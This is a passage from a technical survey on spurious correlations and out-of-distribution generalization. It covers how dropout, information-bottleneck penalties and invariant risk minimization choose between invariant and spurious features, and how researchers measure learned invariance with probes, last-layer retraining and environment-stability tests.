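| Dropout rate | Copies of s | Invariant weight | Total spurious weight | Correct before the shift | Correct after reversal |
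|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 100% | 100% |

Without dropout, the model ignores s because the invariant feature leaves no error to correct. At a dropout rate of one half, dropout removes the invariant feature half the time but removes all ten copies of s only once in 1,024 times, so the model shifts its weight to s. Once b exceeds a, the model's answer follows s whenever s and the invariant feature disagree, so it gets every case wrong after the reversal. This never happens with one copy of s, but with ten copies it happens at any dropout rate above about 0.19, just below the 0.2 commonly used for inputs.

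The minimax guarantee holds here but doesn't help. With ten copies, the dropout training loss is 0.21, which is an upper bound on the loss under any allowed distortion. After the reversal, the squared error is 2.07, about ten times as large.

The number of copies matters because dropout removes each one separately. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) describes a practical version of this problem. Neighbouring values in an image network's feature maps are highly correlated, so dropping a few at random has little effect, and one remedy is to drop whole maps. In the example, using a single coin toss to decide whether to drop all ten copies would bring the weights back to 0.37 and 0.28, but this requires knowing which units are copies or having them all in the same map.

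Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a more general result for ridge regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. Ridge regression is equivalent to dropout if all the features have the same average square. They assume that the label depends only on the invariant features, plus random noise. To measure reliance on the spurious features, they replace the invariant features with unrelated ones and calculate how strongly the output still varies with the original label. For example, they might replace a boat with a truck but keep the boat's blue background. Without a penalty, this reliance averages zero if there is enough data to determine the weights. With a penalty, it is generally not zero, and the penalty strength that gives the lowest loss on new data from the training distribution lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rises with the penalty. Choosing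 a dropout rate by its accuracy on ordinary held-out data may therefore increase reliance on spurious features.

### When spreading the evidence helps

The same tendency is useful if the invariant evidence is spread across many features. A modified version of the example has ten weak invariant features, each agreeing with y in 80% of cases, with independent errors, and only one copy of s. Ordinary training gives the ten features a total weight of 0.86 and s a weight of 0.44. A dropout rate of one half changes these to 0.94 and 0.20. After s reverses, the model trained with dropout is right in 88% of cases, compared with 68% without it.

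Text often has this structure, because a document contains many words that each give a little evidence about its topic. In *Altitude Training*, Wager, Fithian and colleagues (2014) studied documents whose words occur independently given the topic. Dropout deletes random words during training, so the classifier trains on a harder task than the one it is tested on. A classifier that does reasonably well on documents with half their words deleted should do very well on whole ones. In their illustration, the classifier's score on whole documents has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A negative score is an error, which happens 0.6% of the time. Deleting half the words halves both the mean and the variance, which raises the error rate to 3.9%.

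This gives a better guarantee about learning from limited data. If a bound for ordinary training limits the excess error (the amount above the best possible) to 0.1, the exponent doubles at δ = 0.5, so the corresponding bound is about 0.1² = 0.01 plus a term that shrinks as documents get longer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result requires that no small group of words carries most of the signal, and the paper says dropout can't be expected to do well otherwise. It also assumes that test documents come from the same distribution as the training documents. It therefore explains why dropout suits evidence spread across many words, but not whether that evidence will stay predictive if the distribution changes.

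Dropout can also disadvantage an invariant feature because the feature takes several inputs to compute. A single pixel can show green, but recognising a hump takes many pixels together. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, point out that at dropout rate δ, k inputs all survive with probability (1 − δ)^k. At a rate of one half, that is 50% for one input but about 6% for four, so training learns the four-way combination much more slowly. They also added a class to a text dataset and made it depend jointly on one, two or three added features. The best dropout rates were 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125 respectively.

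Dropout has been described as a defence against "spurious" interactions, meaning patterns that a network finds in pure noise. But it can increase a network's reliance on spurious features in the sense used here. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows in a simplified setting that, even without dropout, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual training method, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time) is biased towards an easy spurious feature over an invariant one that combines two inputs. Dropout on the inputs would add to that bias.

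### Hidden units and label noise

In a linear model, the data fixes the number of copies of each feature, but a neural network can make its own. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a sign of this in small networks that solve three logic tasks at once. As the dropout rate rose, an estimate of the number of distinct features in the network fell by up to 50%, with the largest drops in narrow networks. The paper's hypothesis is that the network encodes each feature in several units so that it survives dropout, which leaves less room for other features.

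If a network copied every feature equally, the damage in the example would be smaller. With ten copies each of the invariant feature and s, the weights at δ = 0.5 are 0.73 and 0.23, so the model still gets every case right after the reversal. The result therefore depends on which feature the network copies more, which the linear theory can't predict. The minimax result extends to a network's last hidden layer, with the hidden units in place of the features, but it still covers only independent distortions of those units. In one experiment with planted spurious features, *Continual Feature Selection* (2022) applied dropout just before the last layer at rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and found no improvement at any of them.

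Most of this theory averages over the dropout noise and leaves out the course of training. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) also points out this gap. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, follow training step by step in a network with one hidden layer. A fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs, with random noise added to each label. A "student" network with at least as many hidden units as the teacher learns from a new example at each step. For inputs with very many dimensions, they derive equations that describe the student's progress exactly.

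In the simplest case, the teacher network has one hidden unit and the student network has two. Each student unit's weights have a part that matches the teacher and a random part learned from noise. Without dropout, both units train on the same examples and acquire similar random parts, which add up in the output. Dropout often trains one unit while the other is absent, so their random parts become less alike and partly cancel. Each unit receives fewer updates and so matches the teacher less well than it would without dropout, but the network as a whole makes smaller errors.

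The best dropout rate increases with the amount of label noise. For early training in this two-unit case, with a learning rate of 1, their formula gives a best rate of about 0.09 without label noise and 0.66 when the noise has a variance of 1. If the learning rate is also tuned, the best early choice is no dropout at all. Too much dropout has another cost later in training, when the teacher has several units. Above a critical rate, the student's units never specialise in different parts of the task, and each remains an equal mixture of all the teacher's units. (This concerns networks trained from scratch, so it doesn't rule out very high rates when fine-tuning a pretrained network.)

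Noisy labels are not a reason to use more dropout when a spurious feature is present. The theory assumes unpredictable noise, but in Colored MNIST with a quarter of the labels flipped, color helps predict which labels are flipped. We can apply the linear penalty to this case by treating outline and color each as a single feature with values of +1 and −1. Color then gets 3.3 times the weight of the outline without dropout and 2.1 times at a rate of one half. The ratio falls as the rate rises but never goes below 1.6, so the model follows color at every dropout rate.

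## When compression selects the invariant feature

Dropout acts on each unit separately, so its effect depends on how a network spreads a feature over its units, whereas the effect of an information-bottleneck penalty depends on the total information in the representation. Ahuja and colleagues worked out when such a penalty makes a model discard a spurious feature and when it makes the model discard the invariant one. In their theory, the representation Z is a deterministic function of the input X, so I(X;Z) equals the entropy H(Z). Compression therefore means choosing the lowest-entropy representation among those that predict well enough.

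### Two examples with opposite results

The first example reuses the two bits that agree 90% of the time. The invariant bit equals the label, and the other bit is spurious. The table gives the entropy of each choice in nats and its error rate.

| What the representation keeps | Entropy | Training error |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1.02 nats | 0% |
| Invariant bit only | 0.69 nats | 0% |
| Spurious bit only | 0.69 nats | 10% |

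Compression selects the invariant bit, which has the lowest entropy of the representations that make no errors.

Neither ERM nor IRM necessarily makes this choice. Suppose a linear classifier adds w₁ times the invariant bit to w₂ times the spurious bit, and answers "cow" if the total is at least half of w₁ + w₂. Any weights with w₁ > |w₂| classify every training picture correctly. They therefore make no errors in any environment, so if the loss counts errors, they all pass IRM's test, however many environments there are. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.75. A camel on grass has an invariant bit of 0 and a spurious bit of 1, so its total is 0.5 and the classifier is right. But if a later camel stands on grass three times as green, the spurious value is 3, so the total is 1.5 and the classifier answers "cow".

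In the second example, the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of two invariant bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Random noise flips the label in, say, a quarter of cases. The spurious bit copies this noisy label correctly 90% of the time.

| What the representation keeps | Entropy | Training error | Uncertainty left about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both invariant bits | 1.39 nats | 25% | 0.56 nats |
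| Spurious bit only | 0.69 nats | 10% | 0.33 nats |
| All three bits | 2.00 nats | 10% | 0.28 nats |

Here the spurious bit takes less information to store than the invariant pair and also predicts the label better. Of the four options, the bottleneck objective is lowest for keeping all three bits when β is below about 0.04, for keeping only the spurious bit from there to 0.53, and for keeping nothing above that, so it is never lowest for keeping only the invariant pair. An encoder that could compute the XOR of the pair would need only one bit for the invariant information, the same as for the spurious bit, but its objective would still be higher because the XOR predicts the label less well.

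In the first example, the spurious bit copies the invariant feature, so it adds nothing once that feature is known. In the second, it copies the label, including the flips. Random labelling mistakes don't make the invariant features only partially informative unless the spurious feature carries information about the mistakes, as color does in Colored MNIST.

IRM can help in the second example if the spurious bit's reliability varies between two environments, as the background's did between the two countries. IRM then needs a loss that depends on confidence as well as errors, because if the loss only counts errors, following the spurious bit is the best use of that bit in both environments. Ahuja and colleagues add a third example with both kinds of spurious bit, one copying the invariant feature and one copying the label. IRM rules out the copy of the label, and compression removes the copy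 of the invariant feature, which IRM allows.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems extend these examples to features with many dimensions. The input is an invertible linear mixture of invariant and spurious features, whose distributions may change between environments. For classification, a flat boundary that is the same in every environment divides the invariant features into two classes. Noise then flips each label with a fixed probability q below one half, independently of all the features. The goal is an error rate of at most q in every possible environment.

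Theorem 2 shows that if the invariant features in training are bounded and there is a gap between the two classes, every deterministic algorithm has an error above q in some environment. Several boundaries fit into the gap, and the training data don't identify the true one. If some examples in a later environment fall between two candidate boundaries, their correct labels depend on which candidate is true. Support overlap for the invariant features excludes these environments. Linear regression doesn't need this condition, because the values of a linear function in one region determine it everywhere, while a class label only shows which side of the boundary an example is on.

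Theorem 3 covers ERM and IRM when the invariant features do overlap. Both methods succeed if every combination of invariant and spurious feature values at test time also occurred in training. Even then, some of their solutions rely on spurious features, but this causes no errors. If the spurious features can take new values, as the very green grass did, both methods fail, and so does any classifier that gives those features weight.

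The failure in Theorem 3 differs from the usual cow example, in which grass and sand both appear in training and only their pairing with the animals changes. If training includes even a few cows on sand and camels on grass, Theorem 3 implies that ERM still succeeds when the pairing changes. Like the similar result of Zhou and colleagues, this holds for exact solutions but not necessarily for a trained network.

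Theorem 4 shows when compression helps, and its first part covers fully informative invariant features. It keeps the conditions on the invariant features and also requires that, in training, the spurious features equal a linear function of the invariant features plus independent, bounded, zero-mean noise. Under these conditions, IB-ERM and IB-IRM succeed, while ERM and IRM fail.

1. Take any classifier with the lowest possible training error, q. Its output for a given animal varies with the noise in the background, but always stays on the correct side of the boundary.
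2. Replace that output with its average over the background noise. An average of numbers on the correct side is also on the correct side, so the error rate is unchanged.
3. The averaged output no longer contains the background noise. Adding independent noise to a quantity raises its entropy, so the averaged output has lower entropy than the original.

Any weight that passes background noise to the output adds entropy without reducing errors. The second part of Theorem 4 shows that in linear regression with partially informative invariant features, IRM and IB-IRM succeed, while ERM and IB-ERM fail.

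| Setting | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, no support overlap for invariant features | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Classification, fully informative, only invariant features overlap | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Regression, partially informative | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

IB-IRM is the only method that succeeds in both of the last two rows, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it to anyone who doesn't know how informative the invariant features are. However, compression contributes nothing in the regression case, since IRM succeeds there without it. That result requires more than 2d training environments, where d is the number of input values, or about 300,000 for color photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

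Later work still relies on the favorable case. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Graph Learning Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. They define invariant features as fully informative, then use compression without knowing which environment each graph came from. If the invariant features of real molecules are only partially informative, compression can fail in the way the second example shows.

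### Variance in place of entropy

Entropy is difficult to minimise directly, so Ahuja and colleagues penalise variance. Among all continuous distributions with variance σ², the normal distribution has the highest entropy, ½ ln(2πeσ²). Reducing the variance therefore lowers an upper limit on the entropy. The quantity they minimise is the sum over environments e of

loss in e + λ × (IRMv1 penalty in e) + γ × Var(Z).

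Setting λ to zero gives IB-ERM. The theory includes a small noise term only to stop the entropy of a continuous output from falling without limit as the output shrinks. The training loss adds no noise, so IB-ERM's successes support penalising the spread of a representation but don't show that VIB or dropout would work.

Variance can also rank features differently from entropy. A feature that is always −5 or 5 holds at most one bit but can have a variance of 25. A feature spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a variance of only ⅓, although storing it exactly would take infinitely many bits. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that tighter approximations are needed, but argue from their experiments that variance is an effective substitute.

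The first example shows what the variance penalty does. If we recode the bits as −1 and 1, the classifier's score is a times the invariant bit plus b times the spurious bit. Multiplying the score by the correct label gives the margin m, which is positive when the answer is right. It is a + b for the 90% of pictures in which the bits agree and a − b for the rest. Theorem 5 uses the exponential loss, e^(−m). The scores average zero, so their variance is the average of m², and training minimises the average of

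e^(−m) + γm².

This expression is lowest at one margin, the same for every picture. Both groups can have that margin only if a + b = a − b, so b must be zero. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, and a model can go on reducing it for a long time without equalising them.

Theorem 5 gives the speed for continuous-time gradient descent, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps. With 90% agreement and γ = 0.58, IB-ERM reduces the ratio |b/a| to 0.001 or less within about 2,600 units of time, when the ratio for ERM is still at least 0.09. ERM's ratio also goes to zero eventually, but the bound on it falls only with the logarithm of time, so reaching 0.001 would take at least 10³⁶⁸ units. Ahuja and colleagues don't prove a speed for the bottleneck and IRM penalties together.

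The variance penalty also avoids dropout's problem with copies, because dividing a weight among identical copies doesn't change the variance of the output. In the earlier example with ten copies of a spurious feature, a variance penalty would leave their total weight at zero.

With squared error, however, the variance penalty can't change the relative weights of the features at all. For a score u with an average of zero and a label y of −1 or 1, the objective is

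1 − 2E[yu] + (1 + γ)E[u²].

Its solution is the ordinary least-squares score divided by 1 + γ. Without dropout, color had 3.3 times the weight of the outline in the linear version of Colored MNIST from the previous section, and this ratio stays the same for every γ. This calculation and the one about equal margins aren't in the paper, but they follow from its objective. So in a linear model with squared error, the penalty shrinks every score by the same factor without selecting among features.

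### Adding the environment to the objective

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, return to injected noise and express all three goals as mutual information. Their invariant information bottleneck (IIB) maximises

I(Z;Y) − λ I(Y;D|Z) − β I(X;Z),

where D is the environment. The first and last terms are the usual bottleneck trade-off. The middle term is the information that the environment adds about the label for someone who already knows Z. It is zero exactly when Z has the same relation to the label in every environment.

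The middle term can be very small for an obviously spurious feature. Suppose the background matches the animal in 80% of photographs from one country and 90% from the other, with equal numbers from each. Someone who sees only the background has 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the animal, and learning the country reduces this to 0.595 on average, so the middle term is only 0.014 bits. Now suppose that, because of label noise, the shape matches the label in only 75% of cases. Seeing the shape then leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Shape and background each take one bit to store, so β favours neither, but λ must be above about 14 before the shape scores better than the background.

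To optimise this objective, Li and colleagues use a noisy encoder like VIB's, followed by two classifiers. The first receives only Z, and the second also receives the environment. If the second has a lower loss, the environment must be adding information, so the difference between the losses estimates I(Y;D|Z). The estimate depends on how well both classifiers are trained. If the second is poor, the estimate will be too small, and the encoder may keep a spurious feature with little penalty.

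IIB includes compression because a few environments may not be enough to expose every spurious feature. In a linear model, each additional environment can identify roughly one. If there are more spurious features than environments, some combination of them can have a constant relation to the label throughout training and then change afterwards. Li and colleagues call these features pseudo-invariant. The middle term can't detect them, but compression can remove them, because keeping two features never takes less information than keeping one:

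I(X;[Z₁,Z₂]) ≥ I(X;Z₁).

This inequality shows that dropping either feature, invariant or spurious, reduces the information retained. It therefore doesn't show that compression will remove the spurious one. In the example that Li and colleagues use to motivate the method, the classifier can use only one feature, and it chooses the invariant one because the pseudo-invariant one predicts less well. In real data, the invariant feature need not be the better predictor.

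Whether compression selects the invariant feature depends on a similar assumption in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022). The method adds to IRM a penalty on H(Z|Y), the entropy of the representation within each class. For a noise-free representation, this equals H(Z) − I(Z;Y), so the penalty is a bottleneck that gives compression and prediction equal weight. Like the second penalty of Zhang and colleagues, it applies only to differences within a class.

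The accompanying proof assumes that Z is a weighted sum of an invariant and a spurious feature, with its scale fixed, and that the two features are independent within each class. By a known inequality, the sum's entropy is then at least a weighted average of the two features' entropies. The proof also assumes that the invariant feature has the lower entropy within each class, so the penalty is lowest when Z contains only that feature. If the spurious feature had the lower entropy, the penalty would be lowest when Z contained only the spurious feature.

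### Spurious features that take less information

Color in Colored MNIST appears to be a case of this kind. In *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2024) use the bottleneck to reduce how much data a small device must send to a server. They point out that color has lower entropy than the shape of a digit, so compression alone may keep color as a shortcut. Their objective therefore includes the same I(Y;D|Z) term as IIB. To avoid training a second classifier, they assume that each environment's best classifier is close to the shared one. They can then approximate the term from how steeply each environment's loss changes with the shared classifier's weights, which is close to what IRMv1 penalises.

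The comparison between color and shape depends on what the encoder can compute before the bottleneck. The pixels of a digit's outline hold far more information than "red" or "green", but a powerful encoder could reduce them to one bit that records whether the digit is below 5. That bit would carry no more information than color does, and the bottleneck penalizes only the information the representation keeps, not the computation that produces it. A linear representation can't reduce the outline to one bit like this, so the difference in entropy remains.

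*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives two counterexamples to IB-IRM in which the spurious feature has lower entropy than the invariant feature. Both satisfy support overlap for the invariant feature. In the first, the invariant feature equals the spurious feature plus noise, and the sign of the invariant feature determines the label, apart from random flips.

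| Environment | Spurious feature | Invariant feature | Label before flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, first | −2 | −3 or −1 | 0 |
| Training, second | 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Later | 1 | −1 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

In training, the sign of the spurious feature predicts the label as accurately as the sign of the invariant feature. The spurious sign is constant within each environment, so it has zero entropy there, compared with one bit for the invariant feature. IB-IRM therefore selects the spurious feature and has 50% error in the later environment. The example is rather extreme, like photographing all the camels in one country and all the cows in the other.

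Their second counterexample has both classes in every environment. The invariant feature is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, and its sign is the label. The spurious feature is −1 or 1 in one training environment and −0.5 or 0.5 in the other, and its sign always matches the label. It has one bit of entropy in each environment, compared with 2.58 bits for the invariant feature. When the later environment reverses the spurious feature's sign, a classifier that uses it gets everything wrong. Here, too, a nonlinear encoder could reduce the invariant feature to its sign, which has one bit of entropy, but the two features would then only be tied, as they are when every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand.

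These examples are consistent with Theorem 4 because they violate its condition on the spurious features. Under that condition, the spurious feature is a noisy function of the invariant one, so using the spurious feature always adds noise to the output. In the first example, the invariant feature is noisier, and in the second, the spurious feature depends directly on the label. Compression removes whichever feature contributes more entropy, and Theorem 4 guarantees the right result by assuming that this is the spurious feature.

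Deng and Jia turn the counterexamples into a general theorem. ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail if a flat boundary on the spurious features separates the two classes in all the training data and those features have lower entropy than the invariant ones in every training environment. They argue that such separation is easy in high dimensions. If the spurious feature takes one fixed value for each label in each environment, as in the second counterexample, ten environments give only 20 points. A flat boundary can probably separate 20 random points in more than 20 dimensions, however we label them.

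Deng and Jia also show that support overlap is a stronger condition than necessary. If later animals have new invariant features, but every boundary that fits the training data also classifies these animals correctly, a model that uses only the invariant features will succeed without overlap. This is compatible with Theorem 2 because their weaker condition limits which environments can occur, whereas the theorem rules out a guarantee for *every* possible environment.

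Their proposed solution asks a person for a small number of extra labels:

1. Train with IB-ERM and find which directions in the input the model uses.
2. Take one example and make two altered copies, with the used directions set to a large negative value in one and a large positive value in the other. Leave everything else unchanged.
3. Ask a person to label both copies. If the labels differ, the model has found an invariant feature and training stops.
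4. If the labels are the same, the feature is spurious. Remove the used directions from the data and return to the first step.

For a model that relies on the background, the two copies would be the same cow on vivid grass and on vivid sand, and a person would call both "cow". Deng and Jia prove that this procedure succeeds in their linear setting, even with a single training environment. The person's answers supply information the training data lacks. With real photographs, though, a large change along a direction the network finds may not produce an image that anyone can label. Results also varied between runs of their simulations, which Deng and Jia attribute to using variance as an inexact substitute for entropy.

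### What a network learns first

Apart from Theorem 5, these results describe the best solution to an objective, and the theorems apply to linear models. When inputs mix the features nonlinearly, Ahuja and colleagues suggest recovering the underlying features and then applying the linear method, but they note that known recovery methods need strong assumptions. A nonlinear network can represent features such as XOR, but training may not find them.

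*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves this for a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of d values, all −1 or 1. The label is always the XOR of the first two values. The third is a spurious feature that disagrees with the label in a small fraction of examples, and the rest are irrelevant. Since the XOR determines the label completely, a one-bit representation of it solves the bottleneck objective at small β. The network learns the spurious feature instead. After about as much training as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees.

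The proof follows the network's weights through training. At first, the weights for both features grow exponentially, but the spurious feature gets a head start. Each update also adds a fixed amount to the weights, and this amount is about √d times smaller for the XOR, or 100 times smaller when d is 10,000. The network soon classifies most examples confidently from the spurious feature alone. The gradients from those examples then become very small, which leaves little signal for learning the XOR.

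This proof requires r to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as the number of input values, d, grows. For a constant r, the evidence comes from simulations and a simplified calculation for a single unit. In simulations with 100 input values and enough disagreeing examples, some units began to learn the XOR around step 500, while a separate group kept the spurious feature.

The paper analyses ordinary SGD without a compression penalty, so it doesn't establish how a bottleneck would change this process, but it does suggest that timing matters. Early in training, a network under compression would have only the spurious feature to keep or discard. Once both groups of units exist, the network could drop the spurious feature without losing accuracy, as in the first binary example. In one image experiment, Ahuja and colleagues gradually increase the weight of the bottleneck penalty over the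 first 200 passes through the data, which would give a slower feature some time to develop before the penalty reaches full strength.

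## How learned invariance is measured

Training may stop far from the solution that theory favours, so researchers have to check both what information a trained network keeps and what it uses. For example, a network can keep information about grass that doesn't affect its answer.

### Reading a feature from the representation

A nuisance probe is a second classifier trained to predict a nuisance or spurious feature N from a finished network's representation Z. To train the probe, the experimenter freezes the network and records Z for many photographs. Achille and Soatto covered part of each CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit, trained a network to classify the photograph, and used a second network as a probe for the digit. The probe made more errors as β rose.

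On new data, the probe's average cross-entropy can't be lower than H(N|Z), which gives a bound in one direction:

I(Z;N) ≥ H(N) − cross-entropy of the probe.

A good score shows that Z contains information about the background, but a poor score may only mean that the probe is too weak. Suppose two units in Z are either both on or both off for grass, exactly one of them is on for sand, and all four patterns are equally common. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, predicts even odds for every pattern, although a probe with a hidden layer can classify the background without error.

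The probe should also read the version of Z that the finished model will use, with or without noise, because noise affects how accurate the probe can be. Achille and Soatto probed the noisy representation to see the effect of the noise itself, but ordinary dropout turns its noise off after training. Suppose a unit outputs 1.0 for sand and 1.5 for grass. With log-normal noise at Achille and Soatto's cap of α = 0.7, the best guess from one noisy output is right 61% of the time, compared with 100% without the noise.

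If N is a nuisance, a probe on an ideal representation predicts it no better than chance. If N is a spurious feature, the probe can beat chance even on an ideal representation, because N is correlated with the label. In the two-bit example with 90% agreement, a probe on the ideal representation Z = Y still names the background correctly 90% of the time. The test should therefore condition on the label by training and scoring the probe on cows alone, half on sand and half on grass, and then doing the same for camels. The probe now scores 50% on the ideal representation and 100% on one that keeps both bits. This test detects I(Z;N|Y), the information Z carries about the background beyond what the label implies. It requires some cows on sand, so it cannot be used on data in which every cow stands on grass.

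### Information that a network carries but doesn't use

A high probe score doesn't show that the network relies on the feature. The clearest evidence comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). One of its datasets is Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

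"Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" tested an image network trained in the ordinary way by replacing its last layer. The new layer was fitted by logistic regression on a small set of pictures with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the combination where the model did worst (worst-group accuracy) rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and the person's sex is the spurious feature, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points in both cases, because the background and the person's sex help prediction on data that resembles the training set.

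The lower layers stayed the same, so a probe of their output would give the same score before and after the last layer was retrained, even though the model's behavior changed greatly. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) also notes that retraining only the last layer leaves the spurious attribute just as easy to decode and changes only its contribution to the prediction. *Complexity Matters* (2024) measured that contribution directly and found that last-layer retraining substantially reduced the weights on units for the spurious feature relative to the weights on units for the invariant feature (usually called the core feature in this literature).

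Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a network's features are good enough and that the problem is how the network weights them. If so, a model doesn't need compression to ignore the background when a balanced set of pictures is available, though a bottleneck has to work without such a set.

Their method also needs the network to have already learned the invariant feature. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the method assumes that ordinary training learns the features both well and independently. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top, which was the spurious feature, and a harder picture below. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the lower picture with high accuracy if it was another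 digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the halves matched in 99% of training images, it could classify the cars and trucks too.

According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the invariant feature well only if that feature has much less unpredictable noise in its relation to the label than the spurious feature has. Colored MNIST with a quarter of its labels flipped doesn't meet this condition, because the digit's outline predicts the label less reliably than its colour does. When a model fails after a shift, it is therefore worth probing for the invariant feature as well as the spurious one, since the invariant-feature probe can distinguish a network that never learned to recognise the animal from one that recognises it but gives more weight to the grass.

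### Mutual information with the input

The total information in the representation, I(X;Z), is the quantity that a bottleneck penalises, but it is a poor measure of invariance in a network without noise. If the inputs are continuous, it is usually infinite. If the inputs are a finite list and each gets a different representation, it is constant. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits whatever the network has learned. Researchers get a changing number only by adding noise or sorting the outputs into bins, and the result then depends on the noise or bins they choose.

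Suppose a unit computes tanh(wx) from a normally distributed input x with variance 1. If the output range, −1 to 1, is divided into 30 equal bins, the estimated mutual information between input and output is 2.6 bits at w = 0.1, 4.9 bits at w = 1 and 2.0 bits at w = 10. The true mutual information is infinite in all three cases. As w increases, the estimate rises while the outputs spread over more bins, then falls as most of them move into the two end bins.

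This effect was central to a dispute about whether networks compress their inputs when trained without a penalty. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, estimated mutual information by binning the activations of small tanh networks during training. They reported a short phase in which the layers gained information about the label, followed by a long one in which the layers lost information about the input. They attributed the second phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and argued that this phase explains why networks do well on new data.

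Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that the second phase depended on the tanh function. It generally didn't appear with ReLU units, which have no upper limit. It did appear when they removed the randomness by training on all the data at once, and networks that didn't compress could still do well on new data. One of their results matters more for invariance. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about those inputs even while the total information about the input rose. The total can therefore hide the removal of a nuisance. (The irrelevant inputs were nuisances, so this result doesn't extend to spurious features.)

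In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) added a known amount of noise to each layer, which makes the mutual information finite. They found that it falls when the representations of examples from the same class move closer together. The earlier binned measurements had been detecting this clustering. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, a review by Geiger (2020), likewise concludes that the reported compression is often geometric and need not be a loss of information.

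VIB and information dropout avoid part of this problem because the noise is part of the model, so researchers can use their KL terms as a guide to I(X;Z). The total alone can't show which feature a representation keeps. Achille and Soatto plotted information dropout's term separately for each position in an image. In pictures of one digit among 21 distracting fragments, at high β, the plot alone was enough to locate the digit. A similar plot could show whether information from a grassy area reaches the representation, but it would be less useful for Colored MNIST, where color and outline come from the same pixels.

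### Stability across environments

Another approach tests whether the network's representation relates to the label in the same way in every environment, regardless of which features the network has. It needs an environment label for each example, but nobody has to name the spurious feature. The three common measures all give a perfect score to a network that outputs 50% confidence for every input, as long as the two classes are equally common in every environment. The scores therefore mean little without the model's accuracy.

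The first measure is I(Y;D|Z), which Li and colleagues estimate from the gap in loss between a classifier that sees only Z and one that also sees the environment D. With limited data, the estimated gap can be too small if the second classifier is poor, as the previous section explained, or too large if it overfits. If the second classifier has k extra weights and both classifiers are scored on their n training examples, a standard approximation gives a gap of about k/(2n) nats even when the environment is irrelevant. With 100 extra weights and 5,000 photographs, that is 0.01 nats, the same as the true gap for the background in the earlier two-country example. The comparison should therefore use new examples.

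The second measure is IRMv1's gradient penalty, which tests whether rescaling the output would lower any environment's loss. With squared error, the penalty is zero if

E[(φ(X) − Y) φ(X)] = 0

in every environment, where φ(X) is the output. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* objects that this is a single equation per environment, and that errors of opposite sign can cancel in it. Its example is a two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with both features and the label coded as −1 or 1. The digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, and color disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The predictor with the lowest training loss among those that pass the test gives ±0.96 when the digit and the color agree, and ±0.29 when they don't, with the sign of the digit. A predictor that used only the digit would always give ±0.8.

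This predictor passes the test in every environment of the same type, including one where color disagrees with the label 90% of the time. In that environment, when digit and color agree, the best output is 0 and the predictor gives ±0.96. When they disagree, the best output is about ±0.98 and it gives ±0.29. Weighted by how often they occur, the two errors cancel exactly. The squared loss there (halved, as in the paper) is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the predictor that uses only the digit. All three give the same yes-or-no answers, so in this example the errors affect confidence but not accuracy.

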